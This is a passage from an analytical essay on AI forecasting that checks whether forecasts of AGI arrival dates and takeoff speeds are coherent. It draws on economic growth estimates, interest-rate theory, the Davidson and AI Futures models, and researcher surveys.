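The economists' other forecasts support slow adoption as an explanation for the near future. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expects workers to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030. The forecast rises to 62% for 2050, so slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the 3.5% growth forecast for 2045–2049.

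Historical evidence partly supports both sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant argues that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed the material world while American growth stayed at about 2% a year. The other replies that growth has accelerated before and has sometimes reached double digits. None of those inventions could do research by itself, so their record is weaker evidence about how AI that can do research would affect growth.

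According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, models three scenarios. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15%. The paper is consistent with Jones's forecast because it gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

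Physical work could also hold growth back. The essay *On not feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Machines like this made corn much cheaper but had only a modest effect on total output, because people then spent most of their money on other things.

How much this limits growth depends on how much work AI leaves to people. Korinek and colleagues assume that when a task becomes cheaper, its share of total spending falls (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Under that assumption, if AI did half of all work at no cost and all workers moved to the other half, output would rise fourfold and then stop rising. If AI did 90% of the work, output would rise a hundredfold.

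The work AI can't do limits how far output can rise, but output could still rise quickly. For 2045–2049, the median economist expects annual growth to be 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. At that pace, a fourfold rise would take about 93 years. Anyone who expects AI to be able to do half of all work by 2030 but growth to stay modest therefore needs to believe in slow adoption as well as a physical bottleneck.

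Korinek and colleagues found that physical tasks also limit research. Even in their extreme scenario, automating research raises workers' productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They say this is probably a lower bound, because their model omits rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways that research and automation could speed each other up.

Bottlenecks had less effect than expected in GATE, another model of AI and the economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth still accelerated when researchers added obstacles such as uncertain investors and workers who are slow to change jobs. Epoch AI finds it hard to justify high confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

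Regulation could keep growth low too. If the law requires a human doctor, lawyer or driver, AI can match their abilities without replacing them. But rules about who may practise medicine wouldn't stop an AI company from using AI for its own research, so a forecaster who relies on such rules still hasn't explained why AI itself would improve slowly.

### When the two beliefs conflict

Someone's beliefs are incoherent if they accept that AI will do all research much more cheaply than people, deny that technology will advance any faster, and can't name anything that would hold progress back. If research costs half as much, the same budget buys twice as much of it. Progress then speeds up unless funders cut their budgets or something other than the cost of research limits it.

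Some obstacles would remain even if AI did all the work, including laboratory work. A trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. Physicists may have to wait for a larger particle accelerator, and there may be too few chips to run many AI researchers at once. Someone who cites one of these obstacles has a coherent view, but still has to explain why it would hold back every field, including software.

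Saying only that new ideas are getting harder to find is less convincing. If AI makes research ten times cheaper over five years, ideas would have to become ten times harder to find in that time to cancel this out. A more gradual increase in difficulty could explain why progress speeds up and then slows again, but not why it never speeds up. But if AI is only 10% cheaper than human researchers, the same budget buys only about 11% more research, which someone could reasonably call no change.

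The nearest official statistic to the pace of technology is total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It has been growing by about 1% a year. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects it to grow by 2.5% a year in 2045–2049, about two and a half times as fast. But in that scenario, AI does years of research in months or less by 2030. Even three years of research in nine months would be four times as fast, and three years in one month would be 36 times as fast. Bottlenecks and slow adoption have to explain why productivity growth speeds up so much less than research.

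Some people may never have looked for a bottleneck because they hadn't taken the idea of AGI literally. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* that, in two years of work on the economics of AI, he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas".

The engineer's forecast of 3% growth in 2040 is close to what economists expect even if AI progresses rapidly. But she expects AI far beyond human ability by 2038, and the economists' rapid scenario assumes less capable AI. She can use their reasons to support her forecast only if she thinks those reasons would still apply to a system that could design its own factories and persuade people to build them.

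### What interest rates can reveal

Investors bet large sums on the future, so economists have looked for beliefs about AI in market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who think AI may kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either belief should push real rates up. In the simplest textbook version:

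real interest rate = ρ + γg + h

Here ρ is how much people prefer to spend now rather than later, g is the growth rate of their spending, h is the yearly risk of extinction, and γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and h is 0, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, and 15% growth gives 16%.

But investors are uncertain, and a 30-year loan covers years before and after AI's arrival. The next table applies the same assumptions to a loan that starts in 2026. In the explosive case, growth is 2% until 2040 and 15% after that.

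| What investors believe | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Growth will stay at 2% | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of explosive growth | 3.6% |
| 50% chance of explosive growth | 4.9% |
| Explosive growth is certain | 9.9% |
| 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, otherwise 2% growth | 3.7% |

If investors see a 50% chance of explosive growth, interest rates rise less than a third as much as they would if investors were certain of it, because savings are worth most in futures where people stay relatively poor. A 20% chance raises rates by only 0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to tell apart from the effects of government debt or an ageing population. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they have ruled it out.

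In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. But rates would also be low if investors expected AGI soon and thought its effects would be modest. We therefore can't infer from rates when investors expect AGI unless we already know what they think it will do.

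Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI will bring medical treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save up for them, which would push rates down. Another objection is that probably few people respond to a risk of extinction by borrowing and spending more.

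*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes another way AI could affect interest rates. In its model, the households that are richest when transformative AI arrives control the most AI labour, so people compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. If the model is right, high rates could reflect this competition as well as expectations of growth, but low rates would be even harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformative AI is near.

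A market rate also combines the beliefs of millions of investors, most of whom have probably never thought about takeoff. An expert's own savings might be better evidence of what she believes. If she predicts that growth will reach 15% in the 2030s but puts her savings into 30-year government bonds at a low fixed rate, she may not have connected her forecast with her finances, or she may be less confident than she sounds.

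## Models that forecast arrival and takeoff together

An expert who forecasts an arrival date and a lag separately can easily miss how the two are related. The connection is harder to miss when building a computer model of AI progress, because the same equations have to produce both.

Modellers don't know how hard AGI is to build or how quickly chips will improve. They therefore give each unknown a plausible range, draw a value from each range at random, and let the model work out a complete history of AI. Then they draw new values and run it again. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website that summarizes 10,000 such runs of one model. Every run has its own arrival date and its own lag, so the runs together make up a joint distribution. A thousand runs might come out like this:

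| | Lag of 3 years or less | Longer lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2035 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| After 2035 | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The chance of a short lag is 50% overall, 60% if AI arrives by 2035 and 40% if it arrives later. These figures must be consistent with each other because they are all calculated from the same runs.

The modeller's own opinion has no such guarantee. Suppose she thinks the model is too optimistic about dates and too pessimistic about lags, so she lowers the chance of arrival by 2035 to 40% and raises the chance of a short lag to 60%. Many tables have those totals, including one where every early arrival brings a short lag and one where none does, so she no longer has a view on how date and lag are linked unless she states one. If she also keeps the model's 30% for "early and fast" and 20% for "early and slow", she contradicts herself, because these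 add up to 50%, not her new 40% for early arrival.

### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The most important input is how much more effective compute is needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks than for AI that can readily do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that his range runs from 10 times to a billion times. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" do a task if it would be profitable to hand the task to AI and the necessary changes would take less than a year.

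The length of takeoff then depends on how quickly effective compute grows. Davidson thinks it will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. Part of this growth comes from AI, and in his simulations AI's contribution to research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

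If AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster. Today's AI is well short of doing 20% of cognitive tasks, so if AGI isn't far away, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be very wide. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives Davidson's probabilities for two assumptions about how many arithmetic operations it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020:

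| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | If the median requirement is 10³⁶ (his view) | If it is about 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The relationship reverses if the difficulty of AGI stays the same and only the gap changes. Suppose AGI requires 10³⁶ operations. With a gap of 10,000, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² operations and helps with research from then on. With a gap of 100, it can't do so until 10³⁴, so people have to make more of the progress with little help from AI. A narrower gap therefore brings a faster takeoff but a later AGI. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter this way delayed AGI by three years, which means takeoff started five years later. For example, if AI would have reached 20% in 2033 and 100% in 2040, it would instead reach 20% in 2038 and 100% in 2043.

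An outside reviewer found this so counterintuitive that *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommends a reminder wherever it might come up. The reviewer also asked Davidson to report both how the results change when one input changes and the rest stay fixed, and how each input correlates with the results across all the random runs. Judging whether an early date should go with a fast takeoff requires the second. In Davidson's model, the answer depends on whether AGI's difficulty or the width of the gap accounts for more of the variation between runs.

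The reviewer saw a good chance that a clever new technique would bring AGI within the decade, with a much faster takeoff than Davidson expected. If no such technique appeared and something like Davidson's model applied, the reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson expected, because Davidson had probably underestimated the gap. This position is coherent, and it links early arrival to fast takeoff through the new technique, which is outside the model.

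Davidson's published probabilities also include his own adjustments for sudden jumps in progress and for obstacles to developing and using AI, neither of which the model fully covers. The adjusted numbers are hard to reconcile. He gives a takeoff of under a year a 25% chance overall but only 15% if progress is continuous. Both can be right only if the chance of a discontinuity is at least 12%, even if every discontinuity leads to a takeoff of under a year. He puts the chance of a substantial discontinuity at about 6%, but he counts a jump as substantial only if it brings more than ten years of progress at once, so smaller jumps might account for the difference. He also warns that the numbers are "very much in flux".

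With Davidson's settings, the model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that with the newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Anyone who changes their AGI date for this reason also has reason to reconsider their takeoff speed, because if effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of fivefold, AGI comes sooner and takeoff shrinks from 5.7 years to four.

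Epoch AI's GATE model estimates the difficulty of AGI in the same way and also simulates the wider economy. With its median settings, it forecasts AGI in 2034. Neither GATE's developers nor Davidson claim that their models accurately describe what happens after AI takes over AI research, so neither model reliably estimates the time between AGI and superintelligence.

If AI is under human control, Davidson expects its use to lag behind its abilities. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but businesses to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to over 95%. The engineer could use this lag to defend her ordinary 2040, but she would have to answer his counterargument that superhuman AI might quickly find ways around whatever was slowing its adoption.

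### The two models behind AI 2027

For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project used one model to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive and another for the takeoff that followed. The second model estimated how long each later step would take humans without AI help, then how much AI would speed up the work.

In the takeoff model, software became harder to improve as the easy ideas ran out, but in the timelines model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. Together, the models implied that ideas got harder to find only after the superhuman coder arrived, which nobody on the project believed. The group hadn't noticed the assumption in the timelines model and has since corrected it. Each model was coherent by itself, and a reader would have had to compare their equations to find the conflict.

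The dates in the AI 2027 scenario were not every author's best guess. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explains that its overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, although the model's median with his settings was December 2028.

### The AI Futures Model in three stages

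In December 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It has three stages:

| Stage | What AI can do at the end of it | What determines how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace all of a leading AI company's programmers (automated coder) | Trends in the length of coding tasks AI can do, growth in chips and staff, and AI's help with research |
| 2 | Replace all of its researchers (superhuman AI researcher) | How much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how fast it improves |
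| 3 | Far surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks (superintelligence) | Whether research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find |

Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It matters so much because automated programmers soon run short of computing power for experiments, and a company with better taste can still improve the experiments it runs.

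To find out whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, the group imagines that AI has taken over all the research and that nothing improves except its taste. It then compares how long each doubling of AI's boost to research takes with how long the previous one took. If this ratio, b, is below 1, the doublings keep getting shorter, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. The ratio is related to r, the returns to research effort, by:

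b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The AI 2027 takeoff model used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so b was between 0.64 and 0.78, or roughly 0.7. In the new model, the median settings make b about 1.2, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79. If the first doubling takes six months, the difference soon becomes large:

| b | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (AI 2027) | 1.4 months | 17 months |
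| 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 (AI Futures Model, median settings) | 12.4 months | 45 months |

The doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's runs, and b is below 0.7 in 17%. Takeoff is faster than b alone would imply because the supply of chips keeps growing and automated coding helps a little. Superintelligence can therefore follow within a few years even if b is above 1, but in some runs progress stalls until more chips are available.

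The new model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2031, about five years later than the old model's January 2027. The group attributes about two of these years to AI helping less with research before that point, partly because of the correction for harder ideas. The median takeoff also became slower, mainly because the group looked at how quickly AI has moved through the human range of skill in the past and concluded that research taste would improve more gradually.

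### How closely the model links early arrival and fast takeoff

In the group's simulations, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below 0.7, compared with 17% of all runs. So learning that the milestone had come in 2027 would roughly double the chance of a takeoff mechanism as aggressive as AI 2027's, but only to about one in three.

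The link also works in the other direction. Suppose 10% of all runs reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Then about 21% of the aggressive runs do so, and 15% of the runs that arrive later or never are aggressive. Ruling out 2027 should therefore barely change the view of takeoff held by someone who already expects a later date.

Part of this correlation comes from a choice by the model's designers, so the correlation isn't a discovery about the world. Some settings make AI more helpful to research both before and after the superhuman coder, which automatically links arrival to takeoff speed. But the designers also made runs with fast improvement in coding more likely to have fast improvement in research taste. That seems reasonable, since similar training methods might help with both. Removing this assumption would weaken the link but leave the joint distribution equally coherent.

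Other factors have the opposite effect. If automating coding takes far more effective compute than expected, the automated coder will arrive late. But AI research taste also improves with effective compute, so by then it would probably be closer to that of the best humans, and the second stage would be shorter.

### What the authors changed by hand

The group's members don't simply adopt the model's output. Each of them chooses settings, looks at the results and then adjusts them for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland made these changes:

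| | Model with his settings | His own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median date | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90% chance by | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence less than 1 year later | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years later | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years later, or never | 57% | 40% |

He moved the arrival date later and made takeoff faster, although in the model later arrival tends to go with slower takeoff. His reasons mostly explain this combination. He moved the date because the model might contain unknown mistakes, as its predecessor had, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He made takeoff faster because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip design, chip production and the wider economy, as well as the possibility that companies with almost unlimited AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. These omitted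 effects would matter mainly once AI could do most of the work, so they could shorten takeoff without making the automated coder arrive much sooner.

The size of Lifland's changes also fits the reasons for them. Building chip factories takes longer than improving software, and Lifland raised the probability of a takeoff lasting one to three years by 13 percentage points, but raised the probability of one lasting under a year by only four.

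Lifland's reasons for a later date are harder to confine to the period before the automated coder. Undiscovered mistakes could affect any part of the model, and if AI can't make good training data for itself, it may also struggle to go from superhuman skill in research to superhuman skill in law or medicine. Lifland accepts that unknown problems would probably slow takeoff too, but he thinks the reasons for a faster one are stronger. His judgement is coherent, but he doesn't give enough numbers for anyone to check how he weighed the two sets of reasons.

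His forecasts also don't show how he now links the automated coder's arrival date to the lag between it and superintelligence. He gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2032 and superintelligence a 60% chance of following within three years. Given these numbers, the chance of superintelligence by mid-2035 could be as low as 10%. If the date and the lag were independent, it would be at least 30%.

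Kokotajlo disagreed with the model on a more basic point, because he wasn't sure that shorter timelines should go with faster takeoff. Part of him thought that if AI came late, takeoff would be extremely fast. The first methods to succeed would probably use computing power very inefficiently, so later researchers would have a lot of waste to eliminate, and the compute overhang would give them a lot of chips to run the improved software on.

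This is a respectable reason for rejecting the correlation, but Kokotajlo didn't apply it in his forecast. He kept the model's median date and widened the range around it, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. For takeoff, he drew a somewhat faster curve by eye. His two curves imply different dates for superintelligence depending on whether late arrivals bring fast takeoffs too or only early ones do. He said he wanted to think about it more, so his view was incomplete rather than contradictory.

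Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, found a way to adjust the model without losing the link. As the AI Futures Project explains, he thought the model was too confident that the automated coder would arrive soon. Instead of drawing a new curve, he gave the runs different weights. The model's 70% chance by January 2030 became 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 became 80%. Runs with an early automated coder therefore count for about 0.86 of a run each, and runs in which it arrives after 2034 count for about two. Each run keeps its own lag, so takeoff changes along with the dates. The next table shows how this works, with invented figures for the chance of a short lag:

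| Automated coder arrives | Share of runs before | Share after | Chance of a short lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Overall chance of a short lag | 55% | 52% | |

Halstead then changed the lags as well. To allow for AI's help in making chips, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length, equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. This guarantees at least a 50% chance that AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within five years of the automated coder. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum, in case some steps can't be rushed. These limits don't depend on the arrival date, so they weaken the model's link between early arrival and fast takeoff. But every run still has one date and one lag, so any conclusions he draws from the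 runs will be coherent.

### A model that stops at automation

The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable settings, and Thomas Kwa of METR thought it was too complicated. In February 2026 he published a model with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its central equation gives the pace of research:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. When AI does half of the tasks, people can focus on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. In the middle of Kwa's ranges α is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. Most of the acceleration in his model comes from the growing supply of chips.

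Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions. For example, AI in the model never automates 100% of research, however capable it becomes. The model still gives 99% automation in about 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa concludes that extremely powerful AI is likely in the 2030s even if AI never acquires superhuman research taste.

Kwa's main criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns the setting for whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete is easier than the one before. Changing this setting alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doesn't think anyone can estimate it accurately, because task length is too vague a measure of ability. The problem mostly affects the arrival date, since the model uses task lengths to predict when the automated coder arrives but not what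 happens afterwards. Someone could therefore reject the model's dates and still find its account of takeoff useful.

Kwa's model does not forecast takeoff. It treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it has no second phase in which better taste drives further acceleration. Anyone who accepts his arrival date needs another source for the lag that follows, most obviously the AI Futures Model. But that model measures takeoff from when AI can do all of the coding or all of the research, a point AI never quite reaches in Kwa's model. Adding one model's lag to the other's date would combine two incompatible accounts of automation, much as AI 2027 did by accident.

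### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The group moved its dates earlier throughout the year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One forecaster who commented on the LessWrong copy first placed their own views between the two men's, but on a closer look found them close to Lifland's on both milestones. The forecaster expected the automated coder slightly earlier than Lifland did and AI that outperforms top experts slightly later, which implies a longer takeoff. The forecaster also said these views "aren't that stable on reflection". If two dates can each move by a year or so on a second look, the lag between them can change by more.

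The group also tracks how fast events are moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Stretching the scenario this way delays takeoff and lengthens it, so a one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half. Anyone who uses this method assumes that whatever delays AI will also slow its later progress, an assumption Kokotajlo had questioned in December.

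By August, the group had two more ways to date the automated coder: AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the second, which avoids much of the problem Kwa had identified. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that they would have to be 20 times as fast for the automated coder to exist. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and leads to May 2028. The full model, in which the growth itself speeds up, gave an earlier date. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The authors' overall forecasts still differed, mostly about how late the automated coder could be:

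| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In the same update, the group made takeoff in the model somewhat slower to account for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This doesn't conflict with the earlier arrival, because the model's correlation describes how to revise a view of takeoff after learning the arrival date, whereas the group was correcting a mistake about takeoff.

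The authors also agreed to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as was technically feasible. They had previously implied that their forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about these, and some had assumed there would be none. Kokotajlo can therefore expect the automated coder in 2027 on this condition and still campaign for an agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

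In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the model's August runs had reached that speedup by November.

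The group discarded the runs that didn't match the new evidence and examined the rest. A coherent person should learn from evidence this way, and it updates the arrival date and the takeoff together. Among the surviving runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the group also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly in those runs than in most of the others.

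But an event with a probability below 4% is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong. If it is, the surviving runs may have matched the evidence for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts for later years deserve less trust. The authors accept that the model was wrong and list possible explanations, but haven't settled on one. Simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the surviving runs, put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

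All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply a very fast takeoff, with most of the remaining work done within months. If "probably" means 75%, and AI can't reach the second milestone without the first, there is a 47% to 87% chance that the second will follow by the end of 2027, given that the first arrives that year.

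Tadepalli (2026) objects to this step in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's evidence concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Model assumes that getting from superhuman research to superhuman ability at everything else takes only more AI research, so evidence that the first milestone is near also moves the forecast for the second one earlier. Many people who expect superintelligence late reject this assumption. They think AI will need data from other fields that research alone can't supply, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

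Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up research as much as the group infers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI rather than return to an older model, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast. He suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments.

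Someone who accepts the group's 2027 date for the superhuman researcher but shares the doubt about other fields could, without contradiction, expect superintelligence in 2040. She couldn't get that second date by reweighting the model's runs, because none of them includes a shortage of data from other fields. She would have to add the shortage to the model and decide how long it would last.

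## Interviews, public statements and forecasting platforms

Interviews can show why a forecaster expects a shortage of data, or how long she thinks it would last, which numerical forecasts rarely do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research and what might follow.

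The interviewers invited 182 people. They found some through papers on self-improving AI, some through conference workshops, and the rest through personal contacts and other participants, whom they asked to suggest people with views that might differ from their own. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. People who write about self-improvement, or agree to talk about it for an hour, probably take it more seriously than most researchers do, so the counts are weak evidence of the field's views.

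### Agreement up to automated research

Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects by itself. Their predictions diverged after that point. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast it would go. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

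Some of this disagreement may come from the definition that participants heard, which described AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But growth is also exponential if AI's abilities keep doubling every six months, without the doublings getting faster. One person could accept the definition with steady doubling in mind, and another could reject it because they doubted that the doublings would get shorter.

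Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, while one academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants suggested several reasons for the split: company staff have seen earlier objections proved wrong, believers tend to leave universities for companies, and companies need to impress investors.

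Across these two groups, expecting a clear path goes with expecting fast progress afterwards. But this doesn't show that any individual thinks one makes the other more likely. An academic might expect AI to arrive late and improve slowly, but still expect slow improvement if it arrived next year. The groups are also small. Field devised the categories alone and used Anthropic's AI model Claude to sort participants into some of them.

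### Reasons that connect the date to the takeoff

One company researcher expected a sudden change once AI can judge its own answers, because "human time" would then stop limiting progress. The same researcher planned around a separate trend, in which the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months. At that rate, AI would reach 40-hour tasks after five more doublings, in about spring 2027. The two beliefs rest on different evidence, so if the trend slowed, the researcher would have to change the date but could still expect a rapid takeoff.

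Another company researcher compared automated research to a growing supply of labour, and criticized people who assume self-improvement isn't happening today "but one day somebody will try it and get it working". On this view, takeoff has no clear starting point, so an estimate of the lag may mean very little.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. This distinction affects both the date and the lag. If AI learns to judge ideas last, full automation will come late, but AI will already be doing everything else by then, so progress could speed up abruptly. A doctoral student doubted that AI would soon learn to judge ideas, because a few ideas account for most of the value in research, even experienced scientists struggle to recognize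 them, and AI tends to learn what is typical.

Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more capacity, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Two people who both name compute as a limit could therefore expect very different takeoffs. One company researcher thought data "determines the ceiling" for self-improvement, which concerns how far a takeoff would go rather than how fast.

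The interviewer did not ask for a year or a lag in any of the 14 main questions. One question was whether participants had read *AI 2027*, and the interviewer described the scenario to anyone who hadn't. Another was whether AI research might feed back on itself. These prompts may have made a fast takeoff seem more natural. Few participants attached probabilities to their reasons, so nobody can calculate whether their dates and takeoff speeds are consistent.

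### A survey of AI safety leaders

People who work on AI safety are more used to giving dates. In February 2026, organizers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks, and 59 let them publish their answers. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it. The median year was 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. The middle half of the answers for a 50% chance ran from 2031 to 2036.

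This definition is close to FAOL, which AI researchers had put at 2116 in the 2023 survey. The newer question asked about only 90% of jobs, and AI had improved a lot between the two surveys, but most of the 83-year difference probably comes from who answered. People who think AGI is far off have little reason to become AI safety leaders. One critic of the newer survey guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking about AI safety and catastrophic risk. Still, the result shows that asking about jobs doesn't always produce a late date.

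The organizers didn't ask how long superintelligence would take to follow AGI, but they did ask for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 25%. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so their dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. We can infer little about takeoff from this, because even someone who expects AGI in 2040 leaves sixty years for a catastrophe, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

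In the online discussion of the results, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris for his median time from weak AGI to superintelligence. He declined to give a number because the answer might depend on "finicky details" of the definitions, but said the AI Futures Model was fairly close to his own views. He also gave about a 35% chance that AI would take over within ten years. To be consistent, he must give at least that chance to AI capable of taking over existing within ten years. Although he didn't say when he expects weak AGI or how long he thinks superintelligence will then take, this limits which combinations of the two he can consistently believe.

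### What prominent people have said about both questions

Public figures usually discuss arrival and takeoff on different occasions, so comparing their views means combining separate statements. In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Longterm Wiki pairs this with his forecast of AGI within the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Counting from his 2024 statement, two thousand days ends in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032, and five thousand in June 2038. If AGI arrived at the end of the term, the lag could be from one year to more than nine. The two forecasts are consistent, but mainly because "a few thousand" is so vague.

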